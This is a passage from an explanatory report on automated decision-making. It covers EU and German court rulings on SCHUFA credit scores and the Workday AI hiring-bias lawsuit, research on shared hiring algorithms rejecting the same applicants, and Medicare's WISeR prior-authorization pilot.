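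Because the same score led to different results, the scoring company can argue that the second lender did not draw strongly on it. But the applicant fell only two points short, and a slightly better score would have got her the loan. The answer depends on whether one looks at the lender's general practice or at her own application. The CJEU started from general practice, which favours the scoring company here.

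If the second lender's software adds up the points and refuses her without any human involvement, the lender has made an automated decision of its own and must explain it. It can tell her how it counted her income and debts, but not why her score was 86%. She would therefore still face the gap that worried the CJEU, although a smaller one. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the points and decides, Article 22 may not apply to either company.

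### What a scorer has to explain

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached its assessment. According to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, the Austrian court appointed an expert to advise on what the agency should disclose. The court then referred the question to the CJEU.

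The explanation must allow the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It does not have to hand over its algorithm, and doing so would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. One acceptable approach is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

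Suppose the agency told the invented applicant that an unpaid phone bill from 2023 had lowered her score from 91% to 86%. She could check whether the bill was hers, and she would know that it had put her below the first lender's cutoff. She couldn't learn about the bill or its effect from a page of equations.

Trade secrets were the other main issue. Under Austrian law, a person generally had no right of access if access would endanger a company's trade secrets, and Dun & Bradstreet relied on this, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. The CJEU held that a national law can't exclude access in such a general way. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27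 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, meaning the judge or official examines the material in private.

This resembles the protective order in the New York parole case. The European procedure could be cheaper for the individual, since a data protection authority can weigh the competing interests without a lawsuit. But she may have to trust an official's reading of material that neither she nor an expert of her own has seen.

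### When is a score "determining"?

After 2023, the main difficulty for German claimants was proving how a lender had used their score. Rejected applicants rarely know how the bank reached its decision, and courts disagreed about how much proof to require from them.

The appeal court in Nuremberg, OLG Nürnberg (2025), held that a score is not a decision if the client receives it as one criterion among several and is free in practice to depart from it. The possibility that the score had influenced the client was not enough. The appeal court in Munich, OLG München (2025), similarly expected the claimant to show that a decision rested mainly on the score, and saw no basis for a general ban on automated scoring.

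A lower court, LG Bayreuth (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It presumed that a client who pays for scores relies on them unless SCHUFA showed otherwise. This is reasonable for lenders as a group, since few companies would keep buying information that made no difference to them. It is less reliable for any single refusal, because a lender that generally finds scores useful can still reject a particular applicant because of her income.

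Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2026), treats it as settled that people can demand an explanation of the logic only if there was an automated decision under Article 22, and that a credit report meets this condition if it played a determining role in what a third party decided.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with the disagreement on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of every score for him that it had sent to its clients over the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. It rated types of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–".

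The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria, but not the algorithm. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that order and sent the case back to Dresden along with three parallel ones. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that all four needed a new hearing. SCHUFA had won formally, but on the substance the result was mixed and in some respects rather bad for the company.

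SCHUFA won on the question of whether the score must have affected the man. The Dresden judges had thought this irrelevant, but the Federal Court of Justice held that he can demand an explanation only if a third party relied decisively on a score that SCHUFA sent it. That probably rules out his "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the consumer's own information and never sends to clients. The Dresden court must now check whether this is true. Excluding the base score may matter less than it seems, because the Bayreuth court described SCHUFA as starting from a base score and adjusting it for the client's industry and the type of transaction. If that is right, SCHUFA could hardly explain the adjusted score without also explaining the base score.

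The court favoured consumers on the question of proof. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The court chose this rule because the information is spread across three parties and rights under EU law must be enforceable in practice. The ruling expressly departs from the stricter approach of six appeal courts, including those in Nuremberg and Munich.

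The court also found that, if there was an automated decision, the 2023 letter was inadequate. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrives at its ratings, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and why there are obvious oddities such as the widely varying scores. A blanket appeal to trade secrecy does not remove this duty. But the GDPR does not oblige SCHUFA to explain how scientifically reliable its model is. A consumer can therefore learn that she was refused a loan because of a missed payment without learning whether missed payments of that kind predict anything.

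Under the presumption, the invented applicant can point to the 86% score and the second lender's refusal that followed it. The scoring company would then have to show that her income and debts mattered more than the score, and it would probably need the lender's help.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, doubts that this is a good result for consumers. She welcomes the easier proof, which she calls the "lightning and thunder rule": the score is the lightning, and the refusal that follows is the thunder. But she objects that people get to look inside the scoring only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She argues that this turns a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage.

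The criticism is fair, but people can still find out a good deal without first being refused. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data, their recent scores and a table of risk ratings. A person could use these to look for a wrong entry before applying for a mortgage. They could not learn how much that entry affected their score, which they would want to know when deciding which problem to fix first.

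### A new score and a new German law

The letters in these cases came from a scoring system that SCHUFA has been replacing. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score, which it builds from twelve criteria and presents as more transparent. In a question to the government, published with the official answer (Bundestag, 2026), members of the German parliament objected that people would still depend on assessments that are hard to follow.

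Publishing twelve criteria should help provide the kind of explanation that the courts require, but it does not directly affect who decides. A lender can apply a rigid cutoff to a transparent score as easily as to a secret one, although the applicant will better understand why her score led to the outcome if it is transparent.

Germany has also changed the law that the Wiesbaden judges had doubts about. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that the government planned a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act because the CJEU had brought scoring under the general prohibition. The Bundesrat's *Drucksache 209/26* (2026) shows that the Act dropped the old paragraph on scoring. The new section took effect on 20 November 2026 and is meant to give credit agencies the authorisation in national law that Article 22 allows.

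Before the new rule passed, Bitkom (2026), the trade association for Germany's digital sector, supported the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft failed to provide it. It also objected to an absolute ban on using address data. Consumer advocates have tended to oppose the use of address data because it can lower someone's score for their neighbours' debts.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The draft would confirm that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals. The draft does not define "decision", so it would leave open how much a lender must rely on a score before producing the score counts as a decision by the scoring company.

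### Can a scorer know how its clients use the score?

The same score can be a decision when one client uses it and only information when another does. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), by Nathan Genicot, points out that this makes it hard for the scorer to fulfil its duties to inform people, because some of them apply before it knows what a client will do. Lenders, employers and insurers all use credit scores, and vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, notes that companies use them to set contract terms and to decide who may buy on account.

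The objection is serious, but it understates what a scorer can do. SCHUFA has a contract with every client, so it could ask them whether they apply a cutoff, how often they depart from it, and whether a person reviews refusals. It could also make honest answers a condition of the service. An individual applicant can do neither. The Federal Court of Justice's presumption gives SCHUFA a good reason to start asking, because it will struggle to rebut that presumption without its clients' evidence.

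Genicot suggests a simpler approach: treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee and describe the key factors that lowered it, regardless of how anyone later uses the score.

The American rule deals well with explanations, but it doesn't justify applying all of Article 22 to every score. If every score were a decision, a scorer would need a legal exception even for a score that a lender ignored. It would be better to make scorers explain any score they send out, but apply the prohibition only where the score plays a determining role. That would remove most of the argument about what each client did with the score. It would also answer Hubrig, since nobody would have to lose a flat before being owed an explanation.

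### Token factors

A client can also try to escape the rule by adding factors that barely affect its decisions. The law firm Bristows reads the CJEU's judgment to mean that a scorer may fall outside Article 22 if its client relies heavily on other factors, and it hopes for official guidance on what "draws strongly" means in practice. The scorer and the client both have an interest in describing the score as one input among many, because the scorer then avoids having to justify and explain its scores, and the client keeps a cheap and fast process.

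Suppose the first lender adds an income check to its 90% cutoff, and the check lets through only one more of every 100 applicants below the cutoff. The lender now refuses 97 of them instead of 98. It formally considers two factors, but the score still determines the outcome in nearly every case.

Courts do not have to accept what a document says about who makes the decision. *The Schufa ruling*, published by MediaLaws, observes that the CJEU's test covers scores that play a determining role even when they are not the only factor. Even the Nuremberg court, which was strict, asked for *actual* room for judgment. SCHUFA's side argued before the Federal Court of Justice that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness independently. The court replied that such a duty does not establish how much weight the score carries in practice. By the same reasoning, a clause in SCHUFA's contracts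 stating that the client makes the decision should count for little.

To tell whether a credit score determines a lender's decisions, a court would need a record of what happens when the score changes. A lender could take its past refusals, replace each applicant's score with an average one, keep everything else the same, and run its process again. If 90 of one lender's 97 refusals became approvals, the score was determining the outcome, even if the application form asked for much other information. If only 15 of another lender's 55 refusals did, the score was one influence among several, though it still changed the outcome in those 15 cases. This test works only for a process that follows fixed rules. Where a loan officer decides, a court would have to look at how often officers approve people with low scores, and whether they have the time and authority to do so.

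Only the lender holds the data for such a test, and no ruling so far requires one. A court could ask for the test when SCHUFA tries to rebut the presumption, and SCHUFA could require it in its contracts. A lender that passed would also have evidence that it still makes its own decisions.

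## Workday and the hiring tools that many employers share

Derek Mobley has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through software that employers use to collect and screen applications, made by the Californian company Workday. He says every employer turned him down. He is suing Workday rather than the employers, so his case raises in American law a question that SCHUFA raised in Europe, whether a company that supplies only an assessment can be liable for the refusal that follows. The case also involves shared-model risk, because an applicant who tries another employer may be screened by the same software again.

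### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in IT support and customer service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out his account in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He did not get a job at Hewlett Packard, though he says its requirements matched those of the contract role he already held there. He applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

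Mobley usually followed a link from a job advertisement to a Workday page on the employer's website, where he opened an account and entered his work history. Many of the jobs also required a personality test or another assessment. He alleges that Workday's software then judged whether employers should pursue him. Workday promised on its website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Mobley also alleges that the software was trained on biased data. He says such software can infer race from details like the college someone attended. His résumé also gave his graduation year, 1995, which suggested his age. He says people with depression tend to do worse on the tests.

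By 2025 the argument centred on two tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, and grades the fit as strong, good, fair or low. Mobley says Workday Assessment Connector learns which kinds of candidate an employer disfavours and recommends fewer of them. Workday says the connector only links employers to other companies' AI.

Mobley first filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. It dismissed the charge in November 2022, and he sued three months later, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*,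 he refiled the next month with two more theories, including that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that a software vendor can be such an agent. If an employer hands over a task that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates, the law holds whoever performs it to the same standard, whether a person or a program does the work.

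At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every applicant who attended a historically Black college, without telling its customers. Workday's lawyer agreed that a customer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable in that case unless the vendor could be.

She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not an agent, because its program took no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley's complaint instead describes software that recommends some candidates and rejects others.

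The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley, an "unexpected twist" according to Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII*. The agency later deleted the AI guidance it had cited, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She let the disparate impact claims proceed, since these concern practices that exclude one protected group more than others, whatever the intention. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so she decided what a vendor can be liable for without deciding what Workday did.

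A vendor can be an agent without making the final decision. The CJEU asked whether lenders draw strongly on a score, whereas Judge Lin asked which task the employer had delegated, and taking part in the decision was enough. The employer also remains liable after delegating. This prevents the vendor and the employer from each blaming the other, but it does not establish who rejected Mobley.

Lin reasonably thought the 1:50 a.m. email was plausible evidence of an automatic rejection. But the timestamp doesn't show whether the software rejected the applicant because of Workday's own model or because of a fixed rule the employer had set, such as a required licence. The difference matters because Lin said in a later order that screening purely on the employer's chosen criteria would put Workday in the same position as the spreadsheet company. A log recording which score or rule closed each application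 could show the cause, much as the word "batch" in Michigan's log showed that no examiner had judged Kristen Mendyk.

### Fifteen thousand applicants

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday after 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant qualifies only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

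Workday argued that nobody met this definition because it does not recommend anyone. Lin said that a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as a denied recommendation, and left the two sides to work out whether "fair" or "good" would count too. The applicants do not have to show that they would have got the job. For an order stopping the practice, the harm is having to compete on unequal terms, although a claim for money may require more.

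Workday warned that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. That figure counts every rejection, including those that involved no AI feature. Lin replied that the breadth of an alleged wrong is no reason to withhold notice of it. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, announced in a press release, *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), that people had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

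The case had also expanded beyond age discrimination. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that she also allowed a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies all the claims and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

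### Workday's defence

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Each chooses whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them, and its own recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Two companies built the three features at issue, using different data. On this account there is no common policy for a court to judge, and it would have to examine each job separately.

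Workday also says that for the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from the nearly 500 that had not.

The missing age analysis looks like the plaintiffs' biggest problem, because a disparate impact claim needs a disparity, and that is hard to show without knowing applicants' ages. The comparison of employers is weaker. Most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers, with or without AI, so both would be expected in each group. It would be more useful to test whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones at employers that had the features on. Based on the numbers, though, fewer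 than a fifth of the employers the plaintiffs describe appear to have had a challenged feature running.

An employer that can switch a feature off has more control than Houston's school district had over its teacher scores. But an employer that switches on Candidate Skills Match doesn't choose how the software calculates the grades. If a recruiter with 2,000 applications opens only the "strong" ones, the grade determines the outcome for everyone else, even though a person at the employer formally rejects them. Whether recruiters do this probably varies by employer.

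Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### One mistake at every employer

Lin found Mobley's evidence unusual because the common factor in more than 100 rejections was the vendor, whereas a plaintiff normally complains about one job at one employer. The writer Cathy O'Neil described a similar case in 2016. One employer after another rejected Kyle Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition.

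When employers share a hiring tool, a qualified applicant can be more likely to be rejected by all of them. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three reject her in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If they run the same model on the same data, they all make the same errors, so all three reject her in 20% of cases.

If 1,000 such applicants each apply to all three employers, each employer wrongly rejects 200 of them, for 600 wrongful rejections in total, whether the errors are independent or come from a shared model. With independent errors, 8 people lose all three jobs and 512 pass every screen, but with a shared model those numbers rise to 200 and 800. No employer could detect the difference from its own records, because its error rate is 20% in both cases. The rules discussed in earlier sections are therefore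 poorly suited to shared-model risk, because they mostly focus on one buyer at a time.

### How a better tool can make hiring worse

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published an influential model of this problem in 2021. Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden restate it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which is mostly sceptical of such worries. In the model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, from the same pool. Neither firm can see the candidates' true ranking. Each can use its own imperfect algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the private algorithms are, there is a somewhat more accurate shared one that each firm will prefer whatever the other does. When both firms use it, they make worse hires on average than if both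 had used their own.

In an invented example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to whichever employer hires them. Each private tool ranks them with some error, and a ranking becomes half as likely with each swap of adjacent candidates needed to correct it. The shared tool is slightly more accurate, so each swap multiplies the likelihood by 0.46 instead of 0.5. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a private tool. The table shows the points one employer can expect.

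| | The other employer uses its own tool | The other employer uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses its own tool | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This employer uses the shared tool | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The shared tool gives this employer a better result in both columns, so both employers adopt it. Each then gets 1.236 points, less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own tools.

The loss comes from the second hire. Suppose the first employer mistakenly hires the second-best candidate. Its ranking must have placed the best candidate too low, and with a shared tool the second employer uses the same ranking. A separate tool would give the best candidate a fresh assessment. In this example, the best candidate is hired 88.4% of the time with two private tools and 87.3% of the time with a shared one.

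The result depends heavily on the private tools making independent errors, and it holds only if the shared tool is just slightly better than they are. With 0.44 in place of 0.46, both employers would do better by sharing. The loss in the example is under half a percent, which fits Hedden and Raghavan's description of the gap in the original model as modest.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the independence assumption is realistic. Human recruiters share biases, for instance in favour of attractive candidates and against foreign accents, so replacing a shared algorithm with people does not produce independent judgments. They also cite a later result showing that when firms choose freely among tools, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. They find this reassuring, but a factor of two would be an enormous loss in a labour market, so the reassurance has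 to come mostly from their further point that the loss is usually much smaller.

Hedden and Raghavan also object that a single system could combine many tools. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, with noisy estimates of each one's quality, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. A shared system that averaged every firm's estimate hired the best people. Separate tools did almost as well, and an ordinary shared tool did somewhat worse. But somebody would have to build and pay for all the separate tools before averaging them, and they concede that this may not be practical.

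### What four million applications show

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher at Northeastern University, and several co-authors developed the worry about exclusion in papers such as those led by Rishi Bommasani (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022) and Connor Toups (2023). But for years the evidence on hiring was thin, and nobody had followed the same applicants across many employers that used one vendor's real hiring tools.

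*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a vendor whose assessments are incorporated into Workday's tools, according to Mobley's complaint. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics treats anything below 0.5 as "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

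Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. A rough calculation from the average rejection rate suggests that these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02% if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected from all the positions they applied to than chance would predict.

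They then ran the same test on an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of total rejection there was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the extra rejection in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

That conclusion goes a little further than the comparison allows. Real applicants differ in how good they are, so weak ones will fail repeatedly even if every employer judges them separately and correctly. The economists had designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes much of that cause of repeated rejection. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. Their data therefore show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how many of them were wrongly rejected. They also could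 not see what employers did with the recommendations, though they think an applicant without one was very likely to fail.

To find out whether applicants could have avoided total rejection by applying elsewhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of people through 495 of its models. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Recommended applicants must still get past a human recruiter.

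The study also found racial disparities that do not show up when all positions are combined. US regulators usually look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's, provided the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. An audit that pools many employers' data, as the official guidance for New York City's hiring-tool law appears to allow, would miss these disparities. In Mobley's case, a nationwide statistic could likewise understate the disparities at particular employers.

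### Several vendors, one base model

An employer worried about this might buy from a less popular vendor, or from two vendors at once. How much that helps depends on what the vendors share. The pymetrics data suggest that using separate models may not be enough. Only 42 models served more than one employer, and few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. Most people who failed everywhere had been assessed by different models, each trained on a different employer's staff. But 12 of the games were common to every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. Separate models will often agree if they weigh the same inputs in similar ways.

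Bommasani and colleagues write that models from different vendors can also reject the same individuals, especially if the models share training data, an architecture or a base model, which is a large general-purpose model that vendors adapt for their own products. They cite the 2022 paper and a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and others, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Hedden and Raghavan, who are otherwise less worried, agree that algorithms will make correlated errors because the algorithms use the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles.

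Suppose the three employers each buy from a different vendor, but all three vendors build on the same base model. In 10% of cases, the base model misreads the qualified applicant's résumé and every product rejects her. In the other 90%, the products make independent errors, just often enough to keep each product's overall error rate at 20%. Overall, all three reject her in about 10.1% of cases, which is about half the rate for a single shared model but more than twelve times the 0.8% rate for independent errors.

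So using several vendors helps, but perhaps much less than a buyer would expect from the number of contracts. A buyer can check this by running the same 1,000 past applications, all from people it knows to be qualified, through two vendors' products and counting how many both reject. If each product rejects 200 and their decisions are independent, both will reject about 40 of the same applications. If both reject 150, the second product accepts only 50 of the 200 people the first rejected. Contracts that require each vendor to name its base model and announce any change would also help, because two vendors that use different base models today may use the same one next year.

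But one employer's test can't show what happens to applicants elsewhere. The vendor is often the only company that can see the same person applying to many employers. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to use their investigative powers to obtain this data, and legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. They got their own data because pymetrics volunteered it, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

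### Is it worse to lose every time?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that it matters who is wrongly rejected, even if the number of wrongful rejections stays the same. As Hedden and Raghavan present the argument, a rejection by one firm's algorithm matters little if the next firm uses a different one, but an applicant may end up with no job at all if every firm uses the same algorithm. Creel and Hellman think this is objectionable even if the people shut out don't share a race, sex or other social group, so ordinary discrimination law may not cover it.

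Creel has since based the objection on contractualism, the view that a system is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject a shared model, provided that a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to others.

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that the number of jobs does not depend on the software. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The first firm to choose takes its favourite and the next takes the runner-up, so rejection by one does not mean rejection by all. The worked example seems to show otherwise because it lets employers accept everyone who passes, so fewer people miss out when the errors are independent. If jobs are scarce, some of the extra people who pass a screen will still not be hired.

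This argument is right about the total, which is a reason not to blame shared models for unemployment. It is less convincing about what happens to the same person over time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work, so the people at the bottom of the ranking will change from year to year. But a pymetrics applicant kept the same game results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could be turned down for it for most of a year, and long unemployment can itself make employers less willing to hire. If Behm's account is correct, the algorithm marked him down for something he couldn't change by trying harder.

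Some applicants gain from a shared model. Hedden and Raghavan describe work by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who modelled a market with many firms and more candidates than jobs. When all the firms use one algorithm, a candidate who gets one offer gets them all, so everyone who finds work gets their first choice of employer. Having several offers may also help them bargain over pay. Sending out more applications stops being an advantage, which is fairer to people who don't have time to send many. Peng and Garg also found that when firms use separate algorithms, the market gets closer to hiring only the best candidates as the number of firms grows, but only if very large errors are rare enough. If such errors are common, hiring approaches a random draw, because the highest scores mostly reflect luck.

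The shared model favours people it rates highly at the expense of those it rates slightly too low. This might be acceptable if the ratings were accurate, but an employer has little chance of finding out whether they are, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Lotteries and second routes

Creel's preferred remedy is for each firm to randomise part of its screening. For example, a hypothetical employer with 1,000 applicants and time to read 100 applications could read the top 80 and draw 20 more by lot from the next 300, instead of reading the top 100. An applicant whom the model ranks 250th would then have a one in 15 chance of reaching a recruiter, rather than none. If three such employers share the model and hold separate draws, the chance that at least one reads her application is about 19%.

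This makes the applicants ranked 81st to 100th worse off. All three employers were certain to read their applications before, and now each applicant has the same odds of being read as the person ranked 380th. If the model is good, recruiters will spend a fifth of their time on weaker candidates. An employer might also find it uncomfortable to tell a rejected applicant that she lost a draw, although this would be true and easy to explain.

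In return, the employer learns something about how well the model ranks candidates. Hedden and Raghavan consider the failure to explore perhaps the best argument against shared models. If a system always picks whoever looks best today, its users never find out that it has underrated someone. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely to identify the better of two options than a single group that pooled its information, because an early run of bad luck could put the whole pool off the better one. They also cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data, in which an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates with more uncertain scores chose a more diverse group than one that took the highest scores. A lottery is a cruder way to get similar evidence. If the 20 people drawn by lot do as well at interview as those near the bottom of the top 80, the model's ranking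 is of little use in that range.

Creel and Hellman even suggested a law to stop one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. Such a law would be simple to state, but it wouldn't address rival products built on the same base model.

A different remedy is to let rejected applicants ask for a second assessment that does not use the first model or its inputs. It would reach the people who most need it, since those content to apply elsewhere wouldn't ask. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, of which about 1,000 would get no recommendation at the average rate. If one in ten of those applicants asked for a second assessment and each review took ten minutes, the employer would need about 17 hours of a recruiter's time per position. That is practical for a senior post but probably not for hundreds of warehouse jobs, where an employer might offer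 the second assessment only to applicants who scored just below the cutoff.

The second route has to be independent of the first in practice. A rival product built on the same base model could repeat the first mistake, and so could a recruiter who has already seen the low score, so the employer would have to hide the score until the recruiter has assessed the applicant.

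## Medicare's WISeR pilot and vendors paid from averted spending

WISeR is a pilot in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. A technology company reviews requests for certain treatments, and the contractor that pays the bills must follow the company's finding. The company would therefore find it much harder to argue, as Workday does about hiring, that its customers make every decision. It also earns a share of what Medicare saves by not paying.

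### How Medicare normally checks a claim

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the program but contracts out claims processing. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how private health insurers, called Medicare Administrative Contractors, usually handle the claims, each for one region. They apply national and local coverage rules, which set out when Medicare will pay for a procedure. They may ask for medical records before paying, but in 2016 GAO found that reviewers examined fewer than 1% of claims by hand. CMS pays these contractors according to what the reviews cost, so they earn nothing extra by refusing a claim.

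Traditional Medicare receives most claims after treatment. For a short list of services, including repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, it expects a request for approval beforehand, a process called prior authorization. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative, use prior authorization much more widely.

CMS wanted to extend prior authorization because it thinks Medicare wastes a lot of money. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Paying for each service also rewards doctors for doing more. Medicare's spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and CMS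 credited prior authorization with part of the drop. That comparison spans the pandemic, so it is not very strong evidence. The ambulance programme is a better example, because an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths, although Medicare had refused some patients' rides.

The evidence for using AI in these reviews is thinner, and CMS itself called it "nascent".

### Six states and six vendors

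WISeR began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. Sixty-six companies applied, and CMS chose one for each participating state: Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona. Technical problems delayed the new process until 15 January, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026).

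The first year's list had 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted electrical nerve stimulators, a procedure that repairs fractured vertebrae and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In April CMS postponed two of the 13, deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for a narrowed spinal canal, to allow more time to prepare.

### Three ways to submit a claim

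Take an invented patient in Washington state whose doctor recommends a steroid injection. Noridian is the regional claims contractor there and Virtix is the vendor. The doctor has three options:

1. Ask Virtix for approval before giving the injection.
2. Ask Noridian, which passes the request to Virtix.
3. Give the injection first and send Noridian the bill. Noridian then holds the claim while Virtix asks for the patient's records and reviews them.

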